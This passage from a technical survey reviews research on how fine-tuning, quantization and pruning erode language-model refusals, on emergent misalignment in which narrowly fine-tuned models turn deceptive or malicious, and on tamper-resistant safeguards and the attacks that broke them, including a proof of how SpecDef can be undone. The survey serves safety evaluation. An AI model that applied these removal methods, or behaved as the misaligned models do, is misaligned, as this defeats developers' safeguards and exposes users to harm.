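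Searching for refusal phrases is a cruder measure than having a judge rate harmfulness, because an answer can avoid the words "I can't help" and still be useless to an attacker. In *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), one fine-tuned model answered 94 percent of harmful prompts without a refusal phrase, but a judge gave its answers an average harmfulness of only 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 5.

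Testing on harmless prompts shows whether a model that refuses more after a change has become better at recognising harm. The 4-bit Llama refused plain harmless requests about as often as the original, but its refusal rate was 5.7 percentage points higher on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. The extra refusals were a response to the style rather than to harm.

### Refusal after fine-tuning

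*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) drew attention to the problem. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service on ten harmful examples for five epochs (passes through the data), for less than $0.20. The model then answered harmful requests it had previously refused. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, such as the Alpaca collection of requests and helpful answers, could weaken refusal without any harmful examples.

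Later tests on newer open models support the first result. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned three models on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs and separately on school mathematics and database code. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model | Before | Harmful data, 5 epochs | Mathematics, 5 epochs | Mathematics, 20 epochs | Code, 5 epochs | Code, 20 epochs |
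|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 7.6 | 14.5 | 28.5 | 45.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 29.4 | 42.0 | 34.5 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 14.5 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 52.8 |

Training on harmful data removed nearly all refusals, while training on harmless data reduced them more gradually. The code data seem to do more damage than the mathematics data, but the code set is about ten times as large. If the models trained on all of it, each epoch involved about ten times as many updates, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the amount of training.

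When fine-tuning data is harmless, the training method can matter more than the data's subject. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained models on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, using either full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, or low-rank fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples takes only 25 updates. The next table shows the percentage of harmful requests the models answered and their scores on MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question.

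| Model and method | Answered before | After 100 | After 5,000 | MMLU before | After 100 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, low-rank | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, low-rank | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

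Llama's MMLU score fell by almost 14 points after 100 examples, and after 5,000 it was barely better than guessing, so it is hard to accept Guo and colleagues' description of the loss of general ability as mild. A developer would notice without any safety test that this model was broken. Qwen2.5 is stronger evidence that refusal is especially fragile, because its MMLU score fell by less than 5 points while it began to answer most harmful requests. Low-rank training of Llama on 5,000 examples is probably the most worrying result for a developer, because the model is still competent but answers 45 percent of harmful requests.

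In *Safety Offset Learning*, training on ordinary Alpaca data did almost no damage to safety. After 300 training steps, three models had average harmfulness scores between 1.00 and 1.13 on one benchmark, where 1 is a clear refusal. Wang and colleagues used low-rank training at least in their follow-up experiments, which may explain why their results differ from those of Guo, who trained all weights.

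Wang and colleagues found that a particular kind of harmless data weakens refusal. They reworded harmless requests so that the original model was inclined to refuse them, kept the ordinary helpful answers, and trained on the result. Average harmfulness rose to between 2.08 and 2.82, compared with about 4.6 to 4.7 after training on openly harmful data. An automated content filter flagged none of the reworded examples. On 200 ordinary requests outside the training data, however, one of the resulting models refused about as often as the original, so the training had not disrupted its behaviour in general.

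Four training sets with the same answers but differently worded requests were used to test whether the initial refusals were responsible for the harmfulness after training. The original model refused 6, 18, 49 and 88 percent of the requests in the four sets, and harmfulness after training was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. Training on requests the original model had refused didn't always make it answer harmful ones. When the reworded requests shared a surface feature by which the model could recognise them, it answered only 5 percent of harmful prompts after training. Without such a feature it answered 69 percent, although the original model had refused over 90 percent of the training requests in both cases. These experiments used one random seed, but the differences are large. The results suggest checking how often the original model refuses the fine-tuning requests, as well as filtering them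 for harmful content.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, try to give each training example a risk score. They train one copy of the model on harmful answers and another to prefer safe ones. The differences between each copy's weights and the original weights define a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. An example's score is high if a training step on it moves the weights more along the danger direction than along the safety direction. They report that the scores predict the damage to safety across several models.

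As Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples, its weights moved steadily along the danger direction, and a safety score fell from about 5 to below 1. The direction's name may be misleading, though, because they found it by training on example answers, and any other training on example answers may share part of it. *Safety Offset Learning* gives some evidence of this. Weight changes from ordinary Alpaca data had cosine similarities of 0.29 and 0.11 with those from two harmful datasets (1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one), even though the ordinary data hardly affected refusal.

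Models that take spoken requests show the same weakness, but less consistently. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three such models on recordings of harmless questions. One of them, Kimi-Audio, complied with 4.6 percent of spoken harmful requests before training. The rate was 5.4 percent after training on a random quarter of the recordings, 2.9 percent after half and 32.7 percent after three quarters. When they instead trained it on the quarter whose words were closest in meaning to harmful requests, it complied with 87.1 percent.

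For another model, Audio Flamingo 3, training on recordings that only sounded like the harmful ones reduced compliance from 7.7 to 2.9 percent. Results this irregular may partly reflect differences between training runs. They also show that harmless fine-tuning does not have a single effect that developers could assume without testing.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model produce harmful content that nobody asked for. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. It then gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively on questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, did not show the effect.

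*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it in only a minority of open models. It used 240 prompts in place of the original eight questions, which Betley and colleagues had chosen because the answers were interesting. The choice of questions strongly affects the measured rate of misalignment. GPT-4o had given misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on the eight selected questions, but only 6 percent of the time on a set of 48 fixed in advance.

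Researchers trained each of 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three others, including Llama-3.1-70B, did so with only one seed, so a test with a single seed could easily have missed or overstated the effect.

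In the runs that produced misalignment, it appeared late in training. At the last saved version without significant misalignment, the models had learned on average 93 percent of the coding task. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that stopping early avoids the problem, but their criterion is lenient, because an insensitive test would also find no significant misalignment. An early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one under adversarial prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore interprets their results as showing that stopping early removed the misalignment in one model and only suppressed it in another.

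Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models after fine-tuning on each of 13 datasets, such as incorrect financial advice. They measured eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate after it, the score is

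(r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model always shows the behaviour. For example, if the starting rate is 0.5, a score of 0.4 means the rate rose to 0.7.

Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with Google's Gemma-4-31B at 0.079. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers scored close to zero, so the bad answers caused the effect. Ministral also lost almost 7 points on the ability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Gemma scored 0.425 for deception despite its low average.

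The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may reflect the training method more than the model. In 48 of the model's 64 layers, low-rank training left the part that combines information across tokens unchanged. Training all the weights might give a different result.

Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and misalignment. The findings may still be compatible, because the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested has 70 billion weights, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code. Domingues and colleagues also found that insecure code produced essentially no misaligned answers to the original eight questions. Their higher misalignment scores came mostly from other datasets.

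Domingues and colleagues also show why a test should cover several behaviours. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with the same misalignment rate on the original eight questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

A test should also use the kinds of input that users send. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma3-4B on photographs of faces with racist answers. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 100, the model scored 71 on unrelated questions with images but only 41 on text alone. With a smaller low-rank update, it scored 39 with images and about 1 without, so a text-only test would have found almost nothing. (The paper gives exactly the same score of 39.12 for a different experiment, in which a tenth of the data were harmful, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.)

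None of these studies tested a closed model newer than GPT-4o, and most of the refusal tests used 2024 and 2025 models with 3 to 8 billion weights. For such models, it is well established that fine-tuning on a small harmful dataset can remove refusal. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal, but the effect depends on the training method, the amount of data and how the requests are worded. Results for Gemma-4 and Qwen3.8 suggest that some newer models resist emergent misalignment better, though these results come from only one low-rank training recipe with one seed.

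### Rival explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why refusal is so easy to lose. More than one could be true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply | Forcing the opening words can switch refusal on or off |
| Refusal depends on a small share of the weights | Damage to those weights removes refusal, and protecting them preserves it |
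| The model is pulled back towards its much larger pretraining ("elasticity") | Almost any further training weakens refusal, and more safety training slows the loss |
| The new task and refusal need opposite weight changes | Examples whose updates conflict with refusal do the damage, and other examples are safe |
| Curvature bends the path of training into sensitive directions | Refusal holds at first and then fails quickly, even if the first updates avoid those directions |

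A simple test supports the first-token explanation. Guo and colleagues made their damaged models begin each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". The share of harmful requests that Llama answered then fell from 85.7 to 34.9 percent when the model had been trained on 256 extra safety examples before the damage, and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent when it had been trained on 10,000. The model can evidently still refuse once a refusal has begun. But the test doesn't show why training on harmless data changed the opening words.

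The main evidence for the second explanation is an experiment by Wei and colleagues. They removed about 3 percent of a model's weights, selected for their role in safety, and refusal collapsed. This shows that refusal depends on those weights, but not that fine-tuning breaks refusal by changing them.

Guo's version of Llama with 10,000 safety examples lost fewer of its refusals than the version with 256, as elasticity predicts, but it still lost most of them. The two versions of Qwen2.5 differed by only 5 points. The low-rank results are also hard to reconcile with elasticity, because 100 ordinary examples did not weaken refusal in either original model.

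Guo and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning breaks refusal because its updates conflict with safety or because almost any drift can break it. They ranked Alpaca examples by how strongly their updates conflict with safety and trained three versions of Llama on the 100 with the least conflict. These models answered 53 to 55 percent of harmful requests, compared with 63 to 83 percent after training on random examples. A second ranking method gave 62 to 71 percent, and in one case the low-conflict examples did more damage than the random ones. Conflict seems to worsen the loss of refusal, but avoiding it doesn't prevent that loss.

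*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the curvature explanation. Suppose refusal is sensitive to only ten directions in the weight space of a model with 8 billion weights. A random update would have on average about a billionth of its squared length in those directions, so it would be harmless. But fine-tuning updates aren't random. Even if the first update avoids the sensitive directions, the slope of the new task's loss changes during training and can turn later updates towards them.

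Under their assumptions, the distance moved in the sensitive directions after training time t grows at least in proportion to γt², where γ measures how strongly the path bends. The loss of safety grows with the square of that distance, so it is at least proportional to

λγ²t⁴,

where λ is the sensitivity. Training for twice as long then increases this minimum loss 16-fold. The result holds only early in training. Its simplest version also assumes that the original model behaves exactly as its developer intended, although Springer and colleagues say that weaker conditions are enough.

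The evidence for this theory is mixed. In the Qwen3-8B run from *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, the safety score fell slowly and then collapsed, as the theory predicts. But movement along the danger direction slowed during the collapse, while the theory predicts that movement in sensitive directions speeds up. This doesn't refute the theory, because the danger direction and the sensitive directions may not be the same.

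Guo's measurements confirm the theory's claim that refusal is sensitive to few directions, but they conflict with Springer and colleagues' assumption that this sensitivity is high from the start. Safety training had made the model about a hundred times less sensitive in most layers, and harmless fine-tuning then raised the last layer's sensitivity 11-fold.

Guo and colleagues propose that the damaged model can still detect harmful requests but that its last layers no longer turn this into a refusal. Training on ten safety examples was enough to reverse the damage from training on 100 harmless ones, which supports the idea that it can still detect them. Their general-ability tests don't measure whether the repaired model also refuses harmless requests.

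They also copied the activations after the last layer from the intact model into the damaged one, which restored 97 percent of its preference for refusal. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Those activations determine the next token almost by themselves, so copying them would have this effect wherever the damage was.

Except for Guo's test of conflict, researchers have mostly gathered support for one explanation at a time. A fairer test would run the same fine-tuning several times, protecting particular weights in one run and removing conflicting updates in another, and compare how much of the model's refusal behaviour remains after each run.

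### Refusal after quantization and pruning

Quantization's rounding errors are large enough to affect refusal, even though quantization has no training objective that could push against it. Kaya compared three models with their 8-bit and 4-bit versions. In the prefill test, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content 6.2 percentage points more often than the original, by the judge's labels. On jailbreaks without a prefilled start, the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied 10.3 points less often. The 4-bit Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test, and no 8-bit version changed significantly after correction for the number of tests.

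Kaya tested whether any change of that size would have the same effect by adding other errors of equal size to the weights. Some were the real rounding errors in shuffled order and others were random noise. On average, six such versions raised Qwen2.5-3B's compliance by 0.4 points and lowered Llama's by 1.1 points, although single versions moved Llama's by as much as 7 points either way. Flipping the sign of the real errors reversed both estimated shifts, and doubling the errors made the shifts larger. The outcome therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding errors. Similarly, a verified property can survive coarse rounding and fail under finer rounding.

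The usual quality check can miss a shift in safety behaviour. With half the actual rounding error applied, Llama assigned almost the same probability to a set of harmless reference answers as before, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points.

The number of bits also doesn't predict whether quantization changes safety behaviour. Q4_K_M, a widely used llama.cpp format, did not significantly change the behaviour of Llama or Qwen2.5, but another format with the same average number of bits per weight did change Qwen2.5's. AWQ, which uses sample data to choose the rounding, changed Qwen2.5's behaviour but not Llama's. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows and otherwise comparing each 4-bit version with its original.

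Kaya describes other audits that also disagree. A 2025 audit of 66 quantized models found no method that was consistently safest. In a 2026 audit, some formats changed the refusal rate by up to 57 points, but no Q4_K_M version changed it by more than 3. Another 2026 audit found little change at 4 bits in some models and more refusals in others. All of these results can be correct if each quantized version has its own rounding errors. An attacker can also build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after quantization, which is another reason to test the version that users will run.

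Pruning seems riskier than moderate quantization, although the evidence is older. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) reported that 4-bit models largely kept the original models' results on a broad set of trustworthiness tests, while removing half of the weights made the results considerably worse. Those tests covered fairness and privacy as well as harmful content, so they don't isolate the effect on refusal.

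Quantization can also undo unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget particular content. Unlearning often changes the weights only slightly, to avoid damaging the rest of the model. Rounding can erase these small changes, leaving the quantized model with the same weights it would have had without unlearning. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. They found that models retained on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83 percent after 4-bit quantization. A developer who tests only the full-precision model could therefore ship a 4-bit version that still contains most of what unlearning was supposed to remove.

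## Testing safeguards meant to withstand fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes a language model for its own work usually wants the model to keep refusing harmful requests, so it can take precautions during training and test the result. Someone who downloads a model to remove its refusals will skip those precautions, leaving only the protection that the original developer built into the weights. Several methods work well when the person fine-tuning the model wants to keep its refusals, but outside researchers have broken most of the safeguards they tested against deliberate removal.

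### Keeping refusals while training on a new task

The simplest precaution is to add harmful requests with refusals to the training data. The program then lowers

α · L_safety + (1 − α) · L_task,

where L_safety is the loss on the added examples, L_task is the loss on the new task, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Zhang and colleagues compared several versions of this idea. SafeTune mixes the two kinds of examples. Lisa switches between them every few steps and also keeps the weights from moving far. BackdoorAlign puts a secret phrase into the safety examples, and the provider later adds the phrase to users' prompts to activate the refusals. The right α depends on the task. Training on code left a fairly wide range of acceptable values, while training on mathematics left a narrow one.

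DeepAlign focuses on the first few tokens of a reply, where refusal seems most fragile. Zhang and colleagues say it limits how much fine-tuning can change those tokens and also trains the model to refuse after a harmful opening.

Safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF) limits the direction of each training step. It computes one gradient for the new task and another for a single safety example, in which the model declines to explain how to bypass safety checks. If the two gradients conflict, SPF removes the conflicting part of the task gradient. In a model with two weights, suppose the safety gradient is (1, 0) and the task gradient is (−0.5, 2). Their dot product, 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 2 = −0.5, is negative, so a step that helps the task would harm safety. SPF changes the task gradient to (0, 2), so the step no longer changes the first weight. If the task gradient were (0.5, 2), the dot product would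 be positive and SPF would leave the gradient unchanged. In a real model, SPF removes about ten directions from each weight matrix.

A developer can also repair the model after fine-tuning, for example by resetting or pruning the weights that seem to carry harmful changes. Antidote and DirectionAlign work this way.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B after five epochs of fine-tuning on school mathematics mixed with harmful examples. Before fine-tuning, the model answered 1.5 percent of harmful requests and solved 76.7 percent of the mathematics problems. RepNoise and Vaccine prepare the model before fine-tuning starts.

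| Method | When it acts | Harmful requests answered | Mathematics | MMLU | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 97.4% | 84.9% | 69.2% | 1.26 |
| RepNoise | Before | 35.2% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 3.01 |
| Vaccine | Before | 27.4% | 80.5% | 63.0% | 2.85 |
| SafeTune | During | 29.4% | 82.7% | 65.1% | 1.66 |
| Lisa | During | 12.6% | 83.2% | 66.3% | 1.52 |
| BackdoorAlign | During | 19.5% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 1.49 |
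| DeepAlign | During | 1.5% | 83.6% | 68.8% | 1.98 |
| SPF | During | 0.0% | 84.7% | 69.0% | 1.61 |
| Antidote | After | 15.3% | 81.0% | 64.5% | 1.30 |
| DirectionAlign | After | 7.5% | 83.4% | 67.2% | 2.59 |
| EnchTable | After | 5.4% | 84.0% | 68.5% | 2.17 |

DeepAlign and SPF kept almost all of the refusals and nearly all of the gain in mathematics. But protection can wear off with longer training. When Zhang and colleagues trained only on harmful examples, the DeepAlign model answered 4.6 percent of harmful requests after five epochs and 26.4 percent after twenty. With SafeTune, the share rose from 25.4 to 64.7 percent. They report that SPF's protection did not wear off.

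SPF's results are better than expected from a method that only prevents damage. Mistral-7B answered 23.6 percent of harmful requests before training and 1.8 percent after training on mathematics with SPF. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some task updates strengthen refusal and that SPF allows them. The model may also have started refusing more requests of every kind. Their main experiments don't test this, because mathematics problems and MMLU questions don't resemble harmful requests.

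The SPF paper also proves a bound on how much the safety loss can rise, but the proof assumes that each corrected step is exactly perpendicular to the safety gradient. In the paper's measurements, ten directions cover only 85 to 90 percent of that gradient's squared length, so the rest can still conflict with the task. Even a valid bound on this loss would not bound the share of harmful requests that the model answers. SPF is a promising way to train, but a provider should still compare the model's refusals before and after training.

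### Building resistance into released weights

A provider can also refuse to release a fine-tuned model that fails its tests, or move the weights back into a certified region. It has no such control over a copy on someone else's computer, so the developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, has to act before release.

Representation noising, or RepNoise, tries to remove the information that harmful fine-tuning could build on. Each layer of a model produces activations that carry information about the text being read. RepNoise trains the model to make these activations close to random noise when the text is a harmful request and its answer. Its developers reported that a protected model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

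Tamper-resistant training prepares the model for an attack by simulating one. The best-known version, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts with a model already trained to suppress dangerous knowledge. It then repeats the following steps.

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful data, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
2. Measure how well the copy has learned the harmful task.
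3. Throw the copy away and change the original weights so that the next simulated attack will do worse, while keeping performance on ordinary data. This is the outer loop.

TAR resembles adversarial training, but it simulates attacks on the weights instead of the inputs. It has the same weakness, because the outer loop trains the model to resist the attacks simulated in the inner loop, and an attacker may use a different one.

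### How durability depended on the test

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested RepNoise and TAR using the models that their developers had released. They mostly used the kinds of attack that the original papers claimed these safeguards could withstand.

They first repeated the original attacks with the training examples in random order. The RepNoise developers had always used the same order, so every run gave the same result. At two of the learning rates (which set how far each training step moves the weights), the worst of five runs left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one.

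TAR had similar problems. It was tested on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. Before any attack, the protected model scored about 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. The TAR paper reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45 percent. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each exceeded 60 percent, close to the original model's score.

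With otherwise the same settings, a widely used training program also broke RepNoise more consistently than the RepNoise developers' own program. The original attacks on TAR had often failed because the first training steps were so large that they damaged the model. Starting with smaller steps avoided this, and the attack then succeeded reliably.

The TAR paper averaged its results over 28 attacks, which also hid a weakness. Most of the attacks differed only in their training settings, and only two used low-rank fine-tuning, which the developers already knew largely defeated TAR. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 27 percent and two raised it to 60, for example, the average would be only 29 percent, even though an attacker would use one of the two that worked.

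Even without an attack, the result could depend on the format of the question. The first released TAR model scored about 25 percent on questions in the test's standard format but more than 45 percent on questions in the model's usual chat format. A second version fixed this but often gave nonsensical answers to harmless biology questions. Its accuracy on school mathematics was 4.8 percent, compared with 74.4 percent for the unprotected model. On one test, it also complied with 32.2 percent of harmful requests on other subjects, up from 22.2 percent.

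Training on unrelated data brought back much of what the safeguards were meant to remove. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough. For TAR, Qi and colleagues used data that TAR's developers had chosen for the model to retain. Such data can't teach a model the missing knowledge, so the safeguards must have suppressed it rather than deleted it.

According to Qi and colleagues, the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. The abstract of the conference version, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2025), claims only "hundreds of steps".

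### Removing dangerous material before training

If a model never learned something, fine-tuning has nothing to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on data that included documents on dangerous biology and some on data without them.

They used a language model to compile a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 relevant papers. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, or 8.4 percent of the main training data. A milder version sent such documents from the final phase of training to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training, and scores on unrelated subjects did not fall noticeably. But the developer has to filter before training, so the method can't protect an existing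 model.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over nearly 10,000 steps. The models still performed well below the unfiltered model on dangerous biology. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, another safeguard, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

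The filtered models still did well on the questions when the prompt contained a passage with the dangerous information they needed. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but fine-tuning the model and then supplying the passage defeated every combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested. Filtering therefore helps little when an attacker can look up the missing facts. It also works better for removing knowledge that appears in recognisable documents than for preventing general behaviour such as deception, which a model could learn from almost any text.

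Rosati and colleagues later found that a filtered model could lose its protection much sooner. They fine-tuned several protected models at different learning rates and counted the steps until each model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio exceeded 60 percent.

| Model | Accuracy before | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unprotected | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
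| RepNoise | 32.5% | Not in 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not in 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter | 40.8% | – | – | Not in 510 | 126 |

Testing only at the lowest rate would suggest that RepNoise and TAR withstand more than 500 steps. At the highest rate, the filtered model lasted about twice as long as the TAR model, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report an advantage of ten times or more over earlier methods.

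But the two studies aren't directly comparable. O'Brien and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 and left out questions that a model can answer without the relevant knowledge. On the full test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. Some of the accuracy that the filtered model gained in 126 steps may therefore reflect better test-taking, although choosing the longest answer would not reach 60 percent by itself. Repeating the faster attack and testing only on questions that require the knowledge would show how much of it came back.

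### A wider benchmark

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open models, five of which had added safeguards. For every pair of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings and selected the most harmful result that lost no more than 10 percent of the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without this limit, the search can select a model too damaged to help an attacker. One version of Qwen3-8B complied with harmful requests but scored only 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, down from 59 percent.

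The benchmark rates how harmful an answer is from 0, for a refusal or useless answer, to 1, for a specific and convincing one. Every model scored above 0.74 after the attack that worked best on it. The strongest attack used training examples that combined harmful answers with jailbreak techniques and averaged 0.84, but ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data was almost as effective, at 0.82. In smaller tests, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were no harder to tamper with.

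TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score before any attack from 45 percent to about 18 percent. About eight points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

Some safeguards helped against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues tuned a method called Booster and tested it against an attack with at most 64 steps and 2 percent harmful data. It lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. This could be useful to a company that offers fine-tuning as a service and can limit both the number of steps and the share of harmful data. Against the full attack, the score was at least 0.82 in all versions of this test. The benchmark covered only safeguards that make a model refuse, so these results don't apply to data filtering.

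### Why slower training is not enough

Rosati and colleagues explain why many of these methods may share a limit. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, both equal to 1. If the developer changes them to 1,000 and 0.001, the output stays the same. But adding 0.001 to the second weight now doubles the output, whereas before it would have changed it by only 0.1 percent. Training must therefore take much smaller steps to avoid ruining the model.

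SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few large weight matrices, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches its input, and adds layers that cancel the effect. Scores on general tests changed by at most about one percentage point. With a multiplier of one million, every attempt to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on harmful data collapsed, at all the learning rates tested.

In the small example, an attacker can simply replace the two weights with their product. Rosati and colleagues prove a more general result. If the largest singular value in a network of n layers is M, an attacker can reduce it to

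M^(1/k)

by adding at most (k − 1) · n layers, without changing what the network computes. With M = 10,000 and k = 4, the largest value falls to 10, while the network becomes at most four times as deep. The cost grows only in proportion to k, so an attacker who understands the safeguard can undo even an extreme multiplier fairly cheaply.

The theorem covers safeguards that work by slowing down training. Data filtering seems to be different, because an attacker who restored normal training speed would still need data that teaches the missing knowledge. It is unclear how much data they would need, given the faster attack on the filtered model.

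### Reporting the cost of removal

No safeguard can stop someone who can train a comparable model from scratch, because that person doesn't need the protected weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the aim as making the removal of a safeguard take an amount of effort closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. A safeguard should therefore be judged by how much effort it adds, which is none if an equally capable model without the safeguard is available for download.

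By this standard, even the long attack in *Deep Ignorance* was small. It took about 17 hours on two GPUs and used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion used to train the model. A safeguard that withstands such an attack could still be removed with far less compute than it took to train the model.

A budget guarantee would prove a minimum cost for a whole family of attacks. Tests give only the cost of the cheapest attack that someone has tried, and

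cheapest attack tried ≥ cheapest attack possible.

Tests can therefore overestimate the effort an attack requires, but never underestimate it. Further attempts can only lower the estimate, as happened with TAR. If every attempt fails, the tests show only that those attempts failed. For example, if an attack fails in five runs with different random seeds, its chance of success per run could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An attack that works one time in five takes five runs on average to succeed, which is more work for the attacker but hardly a barrier.

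A useful report on a safeguard would include:

- the number of training steps, the batch size, and the amount and kind of data
- the computation used, including failed runs and the search for good settings
- the range of learning rates, training methods, random seeds and prompt formats that the testers tried
- the score that counts as a successful attack, and the model's general abilities before and after it
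- the result of the most successful attack, not just the average

Searching for settings that work can account for most of an attack's cost. If an attacker needs 40 trials to find them, anyone who learns them afterwards needs only one. Expertise may also become less of an obstacle. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that cost is the main obstacle for an attacker with a model capable of doing the engineering.

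The report should also list the attacks it leaves out. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that someone who runs a model on their own computer may be able to manipulate its prompts or internal activations, which takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues compare a claim with well-defined limits to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating means that the safe withstands an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks.

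*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in the public documents of leading open-weight model developers that they rigorously test what their models can do once someone has removed the safeguards.

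## Proving properties of the training process or the chain of versions

Most of the guarantees described so far concern a finished set of weights or a region around it. A guarantee can also concern the process that produced the weights, such as which data the weights could depend on or how far each version moved from the one before. Differential privacy is a guarantee of this kind, and it survives every later change that doesn't use the private data again.

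### A budget that compression cannot raise

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any single record in its training data. Let M be a training procedure that makes random choices. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private, in the definition that *Abstract Gradient Training* takes from the privacy literature, if

Pr[M(A) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(B) ∈ S] + δ

for all datasets A and B that differ in one record and for every set S of possible results. Here ε is the privacy budget, not a distance between images, and δ is a small allowance for failure. The usual training method, DP-SGD, shrinks large gradients so that no record can influence a step too much, and then adds random noise.

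Suppose an observer knows every record but one and believes there is a 0.1 percent chance that the last one is Anna's rather than Ben's. Leaving δ aside, seeing the model's weights can raise this estimate to at most 5.2 percent with a privacy budget of 4, and to at most 29 percent with a budget of 6.

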